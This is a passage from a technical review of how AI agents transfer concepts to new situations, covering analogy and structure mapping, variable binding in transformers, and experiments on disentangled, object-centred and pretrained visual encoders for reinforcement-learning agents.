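Unprompted transfer is much more common when the new problem looks like the old one. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) tested students whose psychology textbook explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, these students received a problem about a broken lightbulb, in which a strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass around it. The laser is much more like the X-rays in the radiation problem than an army is. With no hint, 81 percent suggested using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10 percent of students whose textbooks did not cover the radiation problem.

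Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a problem partly activates every memory that shares it, and that a memory comes to mind when enough of these small activations add up. Both structural features, which affect whether the solution works, and surface features, which don't, contribute to this. Once someone knows which memory to use, the structural features matter more.

If this is right, the kind of concept that Shanahan and Mitchell want agents to have may be hard to retrieve. A concept that ignores surface detail fits more situations, but it shares fewer features with any one of them that could trigger its retrieval. An agent could instead search by structure, looking for memories in which "something blocks the way", but it would then have to describe the new situation in those terms before it knew which concept it needed.

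### The pillar story

Shanahan and Mitchell describe how an agent might retrieve and use such concepts in a task from Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tests inspired by research on animal cognition. A green sphere, which counts as food, rests on a pillar too high for the agent to reach. The agent can knock the sphere off by pushing a tall box into the pillar. Many children solved this task, but none of the AI agents in the comparison did.

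The account is a "just-so" story, in Shanahan and Mitchell's own words. Nobody had built an agent that worked this way, and they offered the story as a specification of what to aim for. It has six steps:

1. **Encode the scene.** The agent turns the image into a description of objects, their features and their relations: a green sphere on a pillar, a box on the floor, and itself some distance away.
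2. **Retrieve a template.** The description activates a concept that the agent formed from its many attempts to get hold of something. This template has slots for the agent and a target. It also includes landmark states, such as having the target, and a typical sequence of events, such as moving towards it.
3. **Bind the slots.** The agent fills the target slot with the sphere. Some of the template's events now lie in the past and others in the future, and the future ones suggest what to do.
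4. **Notice the gap.** According to the agent's model of everyday physics, the sphere will not fall just because the agent has arrived at the pillar. Something is missing between standing there and having the sphere.
5. **Retrieve a second template.** The agent has often poked spheres with sticks and shoved boxes against each other, so it has a concept of moving a target by applying a tool to it. It puts the box in the tool slot and the sphere in the target slot.
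6. **Compose a plan.** Further templates cover fetching the box and taking it to the pillar. The agent combines them all into one sequence that ends with the sphere on the ground nearby.

The fifth step assumes that the agent recognises the useful concept, something Gick and Holyoak's students found difficult. The agent has many concepts, and the story does not explain why it thinks of that one instead of climbing or waiting. The agent may also need more knowledge to bind the concept to the objects. If the box strikes the pillar, the tool touches one object and a different one falls, so the agent must know that hitting a support can dislodge what rests on it.

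### Structure mapping

One way to match a memory to a new situation is structure mapping, a theory of analogy by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. It represents each situation as a graph whose nodes are things such as objects and actions, and whose edges are the relations between them. Here is a simplified version of an example from Shanahan and Mitchell, with each relation written as a line of text. The agent remembers getting food down from a fence by pushing a rock into it.

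| Remembered situation | Present situation |
|---|---|
| ON(food, fence) | ON(sphere, pillar) |
| WANTS(agent, food) | WANTS(agent, sphere) |
| CAN-PUSH(agent, rock) | CAN-PUSH(agent, box) |
| BROWN(fence) | |
| PUSH(agent, rock, fence) CAUSES FALL(food) | |

The agent first matches the two situations. Both contain the relation ON, so the agent pairs the food with the sphere and the fence with the pillar. The relation WANTS also pairs the food with the sphere, which confirms that the mapping is consistent. CAN-PUSH pairs the rock with the box. The fence's colour has no counterpart, but this does not affect the match.

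The second operation is completion. The agent takes the last line of the memory, which has no counterpart yet, and replaces each object with its partner:

PUSH(agent, box, pillar) CAUSES FALL(sphere)

The agent has never observed this. It is a prediction, and it will be wrong if the pillar is too solid to shake.

Gick and Holyoak describe the use of the fortress story in much the same way. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the general to the doctor and the army to the rays, so dividing the army into small groups becomes dividing the rays into weak ones. They also point out that the army and the rays differ in one role, because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the healthy tissue. This mismatch disappears in a more abstract description, such as "full force along one path is impossible". But a description that is too abstract loses useful correspondences,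 so the best level is somewhere in between.

To form a concept from several situations, the agent looks for an intermediate graph that maps onto all of them. For the fence and the pillar, this could be "pushing a movable thing into a support makes whatever is on the support fall".

Shanahan and Mitchell see two problems with using this in a deep reinforcement learning agent. First, the network learns through small changes to its weights that improve its results, but a small change may have no effect on a graph, because each edge is either present or absent. Second, the method needs the scene to be divided into objects and relations beforehand, although the best way to divide it depends on which memory the agent is comparing it with. They also review an approach by Douglas Hofstadter and Mitchell that builds the description and the mapping together, but it still needs discrete symbols.

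### Associative memory and attention

An associative memory retrieves a whole stored pattern from an incomplete or noisy version of it. It therefore does matching and completion in one operation. The best-known kind is the Hopfield network, and Ramsauer and colleagues (2021) developed a modern version that works with continuous numbers. Its update rule is

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

Here ξ (xi) is the cue, each column of X is a stored pattern, and β is a positive number that controls how heavily the patterns most similar to the cue count. The product Xᵀξ gives each stored pattern a score for its similarity to the cue. The softmax function multiplies each score by β, raises e to that power, and divides by the total for all the patterns, which gives weights that add up to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the stored patterns.

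Suppose the memory contains (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1), and the cue is (1, 1, 1, 0), where the 0 stands for a missing value. The scores are 3 and −1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the new state is about (1, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96). One update nearly restores the first pattern, including the missing value.

Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this rule is equivalent to attention, the operation by which a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) moves information between different parts of its input:

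Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each row of Q is a query, which works like the cue. Each row of K is a key, which works like a stored pattern, and 1/√d corresponds to β, where d is the number of entries in each key. Attention averages the rows of V, which are called values. If the keys and values are both the stored patterns, attention performs one Hopfield update. In a transformer, learned weights produce the queries, keys and values.

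Associative memory appealed to Shanahan and Mitchell because it can be implemented with attention, which a network can learn by the usual training methods. They suggested that such a memory could also serve as a model of the world. Given the beginning of a sequence of events, it would fill in the rest, and so predict what happens next.

However, a Hopfield network reproduces the patterns it has stored. At the pillar, it would return the fence and the rock, but the agent needs to imagine a future with the pillar and the box. Lowering β does not solve this, because the memory then returns a blend of old situations, such as an average of a rock and a stick, instead of the box. Shanahan and Mitchell therefore wanted a more "constructive" memory that could fill in a template with the objects in front of the agent.

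Attention is more flexible than you would expect from the Hopfield comparison, because its keys and values do not have to come from the past. If they describe the objects in the agent's current room, a query for "key, blue" returns the position of the blue key. The agent still needs a way to make the colour in its query depend on the door.

### Slots that can take any value

Shanahan and Mitchell regard slots, or variables, as the central feature of a template. In logic, the rule "for every colour c, a key of colour c opens a door of colour c" applies to any colour. An agent that instead learned a separate rule for each of six training colours would behave the same in training, but it would have no rule for a turquoise door. Shanahan and Mitchell therefore think that no representation can have open-ended use without variables that can bind to anything.

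A neural network has to represent such bindings with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Adding the vectors for the separate words is not enough, because the sum doesn't record which words belong together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that the sum of the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" is the same whichever animal does the chasing. In the door puzzle, a red key and a blue door would have the same sum as a blue key and a red door.

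In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It gives each slot, or role, a vector of its own and multiplies this by the vector of the thing that fills it. Suppose red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), while the role of key colour is (1, 0) and the role of door colour is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a colour by every number in its role gives a small grid, and the grids for key and door are then added together:

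- Red key, blue door: first row (1, 0), second row (0, 1).
- Blue key, red door: first row (0, 1), second row (1, 0).

The two scenes now have different representations. In this example, the first column always contains the key's colour and the second column the door's. If a new colour has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the network can put it in either column without learning anything more about the columns.

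Shanahan and Mitchell also wanted templates to fit into each other's slots, so that "get hold of the box" could be one part of "knock down the sphere". They concluded in 2022 that no existing technique implemented anything similar to their templates, and that further work on how networks can learn binding was critical.

### Agents with built-in structure

Zambaldi and colleagues (2018) had already tried giving an agent more suitable structure in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent used attention to compare every part of the image it saw with every other part. They used a puzzle called Box-World, in which a key opens a locked box of the same colour. Each box contains the key to another box, until the agent reaches a gem. Opening the wrong box uses up the key and leads to a dead end.

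The agent with the attention component solved more than 88 percent of puzzles with chains of six, eight and ten boxes, all longer than any in its training. An agent without that component solved 5 percent of the puzzles with six boxes and none of the longer ones. The agent with attention also solved 97 percent of puzzles that required a pairing of key and lock it had seen only on dead-end paths, compared with 13 percent for the other agent. This is good evidence that a network built to compare objects can reuse a relation such as "same colour", although the colours themselves were familiar from training.

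Another approach is to write the policy as a program, since programming languages have variables and loops built in. Inala and colleagues (2020) learned policies as state machines. A state machine has several modes, each with its own action, and conditions for switching between them. In one task, a car has to leave a parking space between two other cars. It drives forwards to the left until it is too close to the car in front, then backwards to the right, and repeats this until it has room to leave. The loop can run any number of times, so the same program also works in tighter spaces that need more manoeuvres. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalisation and reported that ordinary neural policies failed at it.

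*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examines this paper and three others that found an advantage for programs. It argues that the comparisons varied more than the form of the policy, and that neural policies can generalise as well as programs on these benchmarks after simple changes to their training.

In a car-racing simulator, neural policies had been faster than programs on their training track but crashed on unfamiliar ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that they were simply driving too fast for sharper turns. The reward was

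β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|

where V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre of the track. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable compared with staying on course. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete the first training track, 76 percent then completed one unfamiliar track and 69 percent another. All four networks that learned a second training track completed both of its test tracks.

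These percentages exclude the 17 of 30 networks that never learned the first training track and the 11 of 15 that never learned the second. Caution cannot fully explain the programs' success. On the first training track, the program was faster than the cautious networks, taking 61 seconds per lap against their average of 77, yet it completed both unfamiliar tracks.

The results are more striking in Karel, a grid world where a robot moves around and picks up markers. The agents trained on small grids, and the table shows their average return on 100 × 100 grids. The highest possible return is 1.

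| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with sparse observations and its last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The sparse observations, such as whether the square in front is clear, were the same kind that the programs had always used. They are a state abstraction that ignores the size of the grid. With them, a simple network matched or beat the programs on every task, so much of the programs' apparent advantage came from what their designers had chosen to leave out of the observations. The experiment does not show that a network would find such an abstraction by itself.

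Rajabpour and colleagues extend their conclusion to the parking task but still expect programs to have an advantage on other tasks. They recommend benchmarks that require a structure such as a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. An agent would need something like a stack to retrace a long route.

### Networks that learn to bind variables

Since 2025, researchers have found that ordinary networks can learn variable binding from data. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs with lines such as k = 2, j = k and w = j. To give the value of one variable, the network had to follow a chain of assignments for up to four steps and ignore other chains.

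It learned in three phases. At first it gave random numbers and was right about 12 percent of the time. It then relied on the numbers in the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent. Finally it learned to trace the chain and exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy on new programs. To check how it did this, the researchers replaced the part of its internal activity that seemed to represent a number with the same part from a different program. The answer changed as expected in 92 percent of cases for numbers and 87 percent for variable names.

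The network still used its shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and traced the chain otherwise. The test data also came from the same distribution as the training data, with the same 26 letters and ten digits. The test therefore shows that a transformer can learn binding, but not that it could bind something unfamiliar.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, a large language model trained on ordinary text. The model was given two examples of a pattern and asked to complete a third. The pattern was either ABA, as in "cup tree cup", or ABB, as in "cup tree tree". The words, or fragments of words, were random, so no association between them could help. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

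Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the separate units that each carry out attention:

- Early heads compare the words within an example and mark each one as an A or a B.
- Middle heads work out from the examples whether an A or a B should come next.
- Late heads find the word in the unfinished example that has this role, and output it.

The last group uses attention the way the door puzzle requires, searching for a role and returning whatever currently fills it instead of something from memory.

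Llama3-70B learned from so much text that it is hard to tell what caused these mechanisms to develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. To measure how much each network relied on abstract roles, they changed its internal activity from "this word is an A" to "this word is a B", or the reverse, without changing the words. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that fits the other rule.

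The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, it was 5 percent when the network first became accurate. It rose to nearly 100 percent with 500 words or more, and to 95 percent with 100 words and ten rules. Networks trained on less varied data first relied on statistics about particular words, and some developed abstract roles only after much longer training.

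A further test went outside the training distribution by swapping the words' roles. In training, half the words had appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Networks with 100 words and two rules failed, because their associations between words and roles now gave the wrong answer. Networks with larger vocabularies still applied the rule correctly, because they had learned slots that could be filled by words that had never filled them in training.

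The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for binding, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 percent or higher. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, an older type of network without attention. Its flip rate was 100 percent in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

McCoy and colleagues looked for role and filler structure in seven language models. They replaced the models' internal vectors with ones calculated from a version of Smolensky's tensor product formula, and the models' behaviour changed little. They could also edit a binding directly. After they moved "clever" from one role to the other in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Shanahan and Mitchell had cited Smolensky's work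 as an early attempt to combine binding with neural networks. Networks seem to learn something close to his scheme without being designed to use it.

These findings support the idea that flexible reasoning needs something like slots, but they are strong evidence against the idea that researchers had to invent a new mechanism to provide them, since transformers were already five years old in 2022. Shanahan and Mitchell allowed for this possibility, suggesting that enough text might push a large transformer towards a general-purpose way of completing patterns.

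Learned binding is more limited than the use of variables in a program. A program's variable can hold any value, but the networks' slots have been tested mostly with words the networks already knew. Binding may also become less reliable as there are more things to track. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) investigates how language models fail when they retrieve an item by its position among several groups, and proposes that they may also use two other methods.

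The experiments also test only the ability to fit a concept to new objects, one of the two abilities that Gick and Holyoak separated. Yang and colleagues' model saw two examples of the right pattern immediately before the question, and Li and Webb's networks saw one. Showing these examples is like telling students that the fortress story will help. An agent at the pillar must first find the right template among everything it has learned, and then fill its slots.

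## Experiments that give agents abstract visual representations

The language models that learned to bind variables received words that were already separated. An agent with a camera receives only pixels, so it has to extract the key, the door and their colours from the picture before it can match them. Researchers have tried several ways of giving agents a more abstract description of what they see. By keeping the task fixed and changing only this description, they can find out how much of the failure to transfer comes from vision.

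### What a fair comparison needs

Most of these agents have two parts. An encoder turns each picture into a code, which is a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels, and a policy uses the code to choose an action. To compare two encoders, researchers need to train the policies with the same learning algorithm on the same data. Otherwise, an encoder could seem better just because its agent practised in more rooms.

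They also have to state what changes between training and testing, and whether the change is new to the encoder, the policy or both. An encoder may have been trained on thousands of pictures of blue doors even if the policy was trained only with red ones.

Separate scores inside and outside the training distribution are also necessary, because an agent that does badly on the test may have done just as badly in training.

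### Disentangled codes

A code is disentangled if it represents each independent feature of the scene, such as colour, shape or position, with a separate number or group of numbers that does not change when the other features do. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that learns to pick up oranges, which it sees only in blue rooms, and to avoid apples, which it sees only in red rooms. An entangled code might have one number for "orange in a blue room" and another for "apple in a red room", neither of which represents an orange in a red room. A disentangled code represents the fruit and the room separately, so the policy can ignore the room.

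But a policy given a perfectly disentangled representation could still learn to rely on the room. In this example the room predicts the reward as well as the fruit does, just as the wall in CoinRun predicted it as well as the coin did.

Higgins and colleagues learned their codes with a beta-variational autoencoder, or β-VAE. It trains the encoder together with a second network, the decoder, which tries to rebuild the picture from the code. The training needs no rewards or labels. It maximises

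L = E[log p(x | z)] − β D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the picture and z the code. The encoder's output, q(z | x), is a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The first term measures how probable the original picture is according to the decoder. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), a fixed distribution in which all the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight β is usually above 1, and setting it to 1 gives an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE).

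The second term penalizes the encoder for putting information in the code. If the encoder gives one number in the code a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, that number adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to D. This penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, but the number then carries no information about the picture. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 3.8, or 15.2 after multiplying by a β of 4. The encoder therefore uses a number only if it improves the rebuilt picture enough to outweigh the penalty, which encourages an efficient code with separate numbers for independent features.

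This objective favours encoding features that have a large effect on the picture, regardless of their importance to the task. In a 3D game, Higgins and colleagues found that setting β high enough to disentangle the code also made the encoder omit the objects the agent had to collect, because they covered so few pixels. They solved this by comparing the original and reconstructed pictures using the features of another pretrained network instead of pixel by pixel.

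### DARLA

DARLA, the agent Higgins and colleagues built on these codes, learns in three stages:

1. **Learn to see.** The encoder trains on pictures without any rewards.
2. **Learn to act.** The encoder's weights stay fixed while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the codes.
3. **Transfer.** The agent faces a changed environment with no further training.

In the 3D game, the agent received a reward of 1 for collecting a can or a balloon and −1 for collecting a hat or a cake. The walls were green or pink.

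| | Green room | Pink room |
|---|---|---|
| **Hats and cans** | Policy training | Test |
| **Balloons and cakes** | Policy training | Policy training |

The encoder had seen all four objects in both rooms during the first stage, so the test combination was new only to the policy. The room's colour also never predicted the reward, so this problem is easier than the one with oranges and apples.

In the other tests, a robot arm had to reach for an object. The agent was trained in simulation, then tested either in a simulation with mostly new camera positions and entirely new object colours, or on the real arm, with shadows and reflections that the simulation did not include. The encoder had not been trained on these changes either.

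Higgins and colleagues ran the same three stages with an entangled β-VAE and with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures, keeping the architecture and data otherwise the same. DARLA transferred significantly better than both in most cases, including on the real arm. The researchers give its median gain over the baseline agents as 270.3 percent in one place and 2.7 times in another. These figures disagree, because a 270 percent gain would make the score 3.7 times as high.

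They also varied β and found a correlation of 0.6 between how disentangled the code was and how well the agent transferred in the 3D game. However, β also affects how much information the code contains. In the robot task, the disentangled encoder used only 8 of its 32 numbers, while the entangled one used all 32. Shanahan and Mitchell called the abstraction in such codes "modest" compared with what they wanted, but accepted that it had helped agents transfer.

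### A test with thousands of robot policies

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues tested disentanglement on a much larger scale in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021). They trained 240 encoders. Half were β-VAEs, and half were a related type that uses weak supervision to encourage disentanglement. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies to make a robot finger reach a cube or push it to a target.

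The encoders were trained on simulated pictures of cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained on only four of those colours. The researchers could therefore test the policies on colours that only the encoders had been trained on, and then on colours that were new to both. They also replaced the cube with a sphere and moved some policies to a real robot.

In the reaching task, the policies' average success score was 95 percent for a sphere in a familiar colour and above 80 percent for one in a colour new to both encoder and policy. The researchers also chose 50 policies whose encoders seemed promising and tested them on the real robot with green and blue cubes. About 80 percent of these policies brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube.

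To find out which encoders led to good transfer, Träuble and colleagues compared several measures:

| Measure of the code | Colours known only to the encoder | Colours new to both |
|---|---|---|
| How well the decoder rebuilds familiar pictures | Predicted success | Did not predict success |
| How well a small network reads the scene's features from the code, on familiar pictures | Predicted success | Not a reliable predictor |
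| How well the small network still reads them after a similar change of colour | Predicted success | Predicted success, more strongly |
| Disentanglement | Weak link, gone after adjustment | No link |

The third measure is the generalisation score. To calculate it, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of some colours to predict features such as the cube's position from the code, and measured its errors on pictures of other colours. Calculating the score takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube. A robot's designers could therefore use a few labelled pictures to choose an encoder before training any policies.

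The adjustment in the last row controls for how informative the codes are, meaning how accurately a small network can read the scene's features from them. Disentangled codes also tend to be informative, but when Träuble and colleagues compared codes that were equally informative, the more disentangled ones had no advantage. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation of DARLA's correlation. DARLA's disentangled codes contained less information about the whole picture, but they may have made the object and the room easier for the policy to read.

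### Unseen combinations of features

Representing each feature with a separate number should help most with new combinations, such as the first blue door after many red doors and blue balls. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) found that the benefit depends on how much the training data leaves out. Suppose pictures vary in colour, shape and position. In the easy test, the training data leaves out one complete combination, such as a blue square in the top left corner, but includes blue squares everywhere else. In the hard test, it leaves out every blue square. Highly disentangled VAEs passed the easy test but failed the hard one.

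An agent that has never seen a blue door faces the hard version. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), by the same researchers, notes that earlier reports of success may have come from the easy version.

Montero and colleagues saw the same failure when they skipped the encoder and gave the rest of the network perfectly disentangled codes, so imperfect disentanglement can't fully explain it. Having separate inputs for "blue" and "square" is not enough for a network to learn what to do when both occur at once.

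Researchers still debate how much disentanglement helps with new combinations, according to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025). *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on features that interact, where existing methods struggle. For example, rotation and shape interact because a quarter turn changes how a triangle looks but not how a square looks.

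### One vector per object

A disentangled code divides a scene into features, but it does not necessarily indicate which features belong to the same object. An object-centred representation gives each object its own vector, often called a slot. Networks can learn these representations from unlabelled pictures by rebuilding each scene from a small set of slots.

Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared such encoders with ones that produce a single vector for the whole picture or one vector for each region of it. They trained every policy with the same algorithm for two million steps, and also gave some agents the true list of objects in place of a picture. In flat scenes of simple coloured shapes, the benefit of slots depended on the task:

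- **Going to a fixed target.** Agents had to reach a blue square without touching anything else. Almost every type of encoder led to success rates above 80 percent. The exceptions were pretrained encoders with a single vector.
- **Pushing the target to a goal.** Only one of the object-centred encoders, SLATE, matched the agents with the true list of objects, at about 80 percent. An ordinary network trained from scratch did equally well.
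- **Finding the odd one out.** The target was whichever object differed from the rest, so agents had to compare them all. Most pretrained object-centred encoders did about as well as the true list, while encoders based on regions failed.

Slots helped mainly with comparing objects, and only with a suitable policy. SLATE solved 98 percent of the odd-one-out puzzles when the policy compared the slots with a transformer, but 24 percent when it used a plain multilayer perceptron.

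Yoon and colleagues then tested the agents on scenes that differed from those in training. With more objects, agents with slots still found the odd one out. With new colours, every agent that had done better than chance on the comparison tasks did much worse. Even agents with the true list fell from almost 100 percent to 30 percent or less, because the list identified each type of object by a number and the policy had not been trained on the new numbers. Agents with slots were usually more robust, but they had not learned a concept of "different" that worked for any colour.

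New colours did little harm in the other two tasks, where the objects to avoid changed colour but the target did not. This was true for most types of encoder, so slots had no special advantage in those tasks.

### Training an encoder to ignore the background

Autoencoders and most slot methods learn by rebuilding the picture, so the code has to record the wallpaper as well as the key. Shanahan and Mitchell pointed out that this is very different from learning to ignore irrelevant surface features. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) used rewards to decide what the code should keep. Its method, deep bisimulation for control, is based on the rule that an agent can merge two states if they lead to the same rewards and the same abstract states, and it gives two states more similar codes the closer they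 come to meeting that rule.

The method takes two pictures, i and j, from the agent's experience and trains the encoder to reduce

J = (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(Pᵢ, Pⱼ))²

The first term is the distance between the two codes. The rewards are rᵢ and rⱼ, and γ is the discount factor. Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the distributions that a learned model predicts for the next codes, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between them. J is zero when the distance between the codes equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted distributions.

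Suppose two pictures show a walking robot in the same pose, taking the same action, but the background is a street in one and a beach in the other. The rewards and the robot's next positions are the same, so the pictures' codes should be identical. If the rewards instead differ by 0.5 and the predicted next codes are 2 apart, then with γ = 0.9 the pictures' codes should be 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 apart.

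Zhang and colleagues tested deep bisimulation on simulated robots with three kinds of background. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, the other methods began to do worse but deep bisimulation did not, and it did substantially better than they did when the background was natural video. An agent trained with deep bisimulation on drifting circles could also transfer to natural video without further training.

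An encoder trained on a walking task and then kept fixed also let new policies learn to stand and run. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an encoder's representations work for a new reward if that reward depends only on things that affected the old one. They would not expect the walking encoder to help with picking up objects, because it has learned to discard information about them. Lehnert and colleagues' reward-predictive abstractions have the same limitation.

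On a simulated highway with changing light and weather, the agent drove 100 metres in 24 percent of attempts, compared with 17 and 12 percent for two other methods. These scores are low, and the method that scored 17 percent had less severe crashes. The experiment also measured how well agents learn despite distractions, and did not separately test them in unfamiliar conditions.

### Large pretrained encoders

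More recent experiments use encoders pretrained on huge collections of images. DINOv2, for example, learned from 142 million unlabeled images. In many studies, such encoders made ordinary reinforcement learning agents more robust. But Schneider and colleagues found that these encoders made transfer worse in agents with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action.

Schneider and colleagues had changed the colour and position of objects, which also varied in training. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that this test was too mild. They repeated this kind of test and added a type of change that the agents had never seen. They used DreamerV3, an agent with a world model, and replaced only its encoder.

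In the first task, a robot arm picked up household objects from a table. When the objects and their positions were new, the encoder trained from scratch still did better than the pretrained ones. When the table also had a darker wood texture, the agent using that encoder looked away from the table and did worse than one acting at random. In the second task, agents trained to drive on a motorway in clear weather and were tested in fog, rain and darkness. The results table shows how much of their score the agents lost, where a loss of 100 percent means doing no better than random actions.

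| Change | Encoder trained from scratch | Most robust DINOv2 version |
|---|---|---|
| New table texture, objects and positions | 106% | 28% |
| Moderately bad weather and light | 79% | 6% |
| Severe weather and darkness | 87% | 33% |

In the driving task, the most robust version was a DINOv2 whose weights were frozen during reinforcement learning. In the tabletop task, it was a version that updated only the last quarter of the layers. Encoders that could update all their layers did well in training, but their performance collapsed under the most severe changes to the task. They had also lost much of their ability to classify ordinary photographs, so they had apparently overwritten some of what they had learned before.

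In the earlier DARLA experiments, too, letting the encoder change during policy training made transfer worse in every task with one learning algorithm, though with another the agent still did very well. *SegDAC* (2025) reports that encoders trained from scratch during reinforcement learning easily overfit. But keeping an encoder completely frozen can also reduce performance, so *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) proposes giving a robot two copies of the encoder, one frozen and one trainable, and combining their outputs.

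### Repainting the house

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) offers the most controlled comparison. Its agents learned to find an object, such as a bed or a fridge, in one of five simulated houses. The tests changed how the houses and objects looked and added some small clutter, but kept the floor plan, starting points and positions of all the existing objects the same.

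Two of the agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, had world models. DreamerV3 learns to rebuild its pictures, while TD-MPC2 predicts only future codes, rewards and values. Shanahan and Mitchell had hoped that predicting in the space of codes, called a latent space, would make world models more abstract. The other agents used PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model. The table gives success rates for seven of the eight types of agent.

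| Agent | Training house | New clutter, lighting, sky and objects | New walls, floors and ceilings as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, encoder from scratch | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| PPO with frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| PPO with frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| PPO with frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

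Predicting codes rather than reconstructing pictures did not make TD-MPC2 ignore the wallpaper, since it still lost almost half its success. DreamerV3 lost less, but five of its 25 runs never learned the original task. The two agents also differ in too many ways for the results to show which kind of prediction is better.

MAE and I-JEPA allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same architecture and differ only in their pretraining. MAE learned to fill in missing parts of pictures, while I-JEPA learned to predict the codes of those parts. I-JEPA did better in the fully changed houses, with 0.37 against 0.25. Both were far behind DINOv2, a larger network trained on more images, so pretraining alone does not make an encoder robust.

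Srivastava and colleagues also tested changes one at a time. New walls, floors and ceilings lowered success the most, from an average of 0.94 across all agents to 0.66. Replacing only the goal object, for example with a different bed, lowered PPO's success from 0.94 to 0.58, though it changed the picture's average colours by only about one step on a scale from 0 to 255. New lighting changed the colours five times as much but didn't lower PPO's success. The amount of pixel change is therefore a poor measure of the transfer gap.

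The surfaces may have been partly relevant to the task. Each agent trained in one house with the goal always in the same place, so it could have used a patterned wall as a landmark. Repainting the wall would then remove useful information about where the agent was. The effect also varied greatly between houses. Repainting alone lowered average success from 0.90 to 0.32 in one house but only from 0.96 to 0.87 in another.

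### Which changes each representation helped with

No representation helped with every kind of change, and some of the gains come from comparisons between agents that differed in more than their representations.

| Representation | Helped with | Little or no clear help with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled codes | Familiar objects in a new room, new camera positions, a real robot arm | New cube colours, when codes were equally informative | Higgins and colleagues; Träuble and colleagues |
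| One vector per object | More objects than in training, when the agent had to compare them | New colours in comparison tasks | Yoon and colleagues |
| Deep bisimulation | New moving backgrounds, related rewards | Plain backgrounds | Zhang and colleagues |
| DINOv2, frozen or partly frozen | New table texture, bad weather, darkness | New objects and positions on a familiar table | Jones and colleagues |
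| World model that predicts codes | A new version of the goal object | New walls, floors and ceilings | Srivastava and colleagues |

### Does the encoder fail, or the policy?

When an agent fails after its environment changes in appearance, researchers usually say either that the encoder produces a misleading code for the new image or that the code is accurate but the policy responds to it badly.

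Träuble and colleagues' results support the encoder explanation for pictures that are new to the encoder. When the small network could still recover the cube's position after a colour change, the policies tended to succeed too. Success in training predicted success with colours new to the policy only when the encoder had been trained on those colours.

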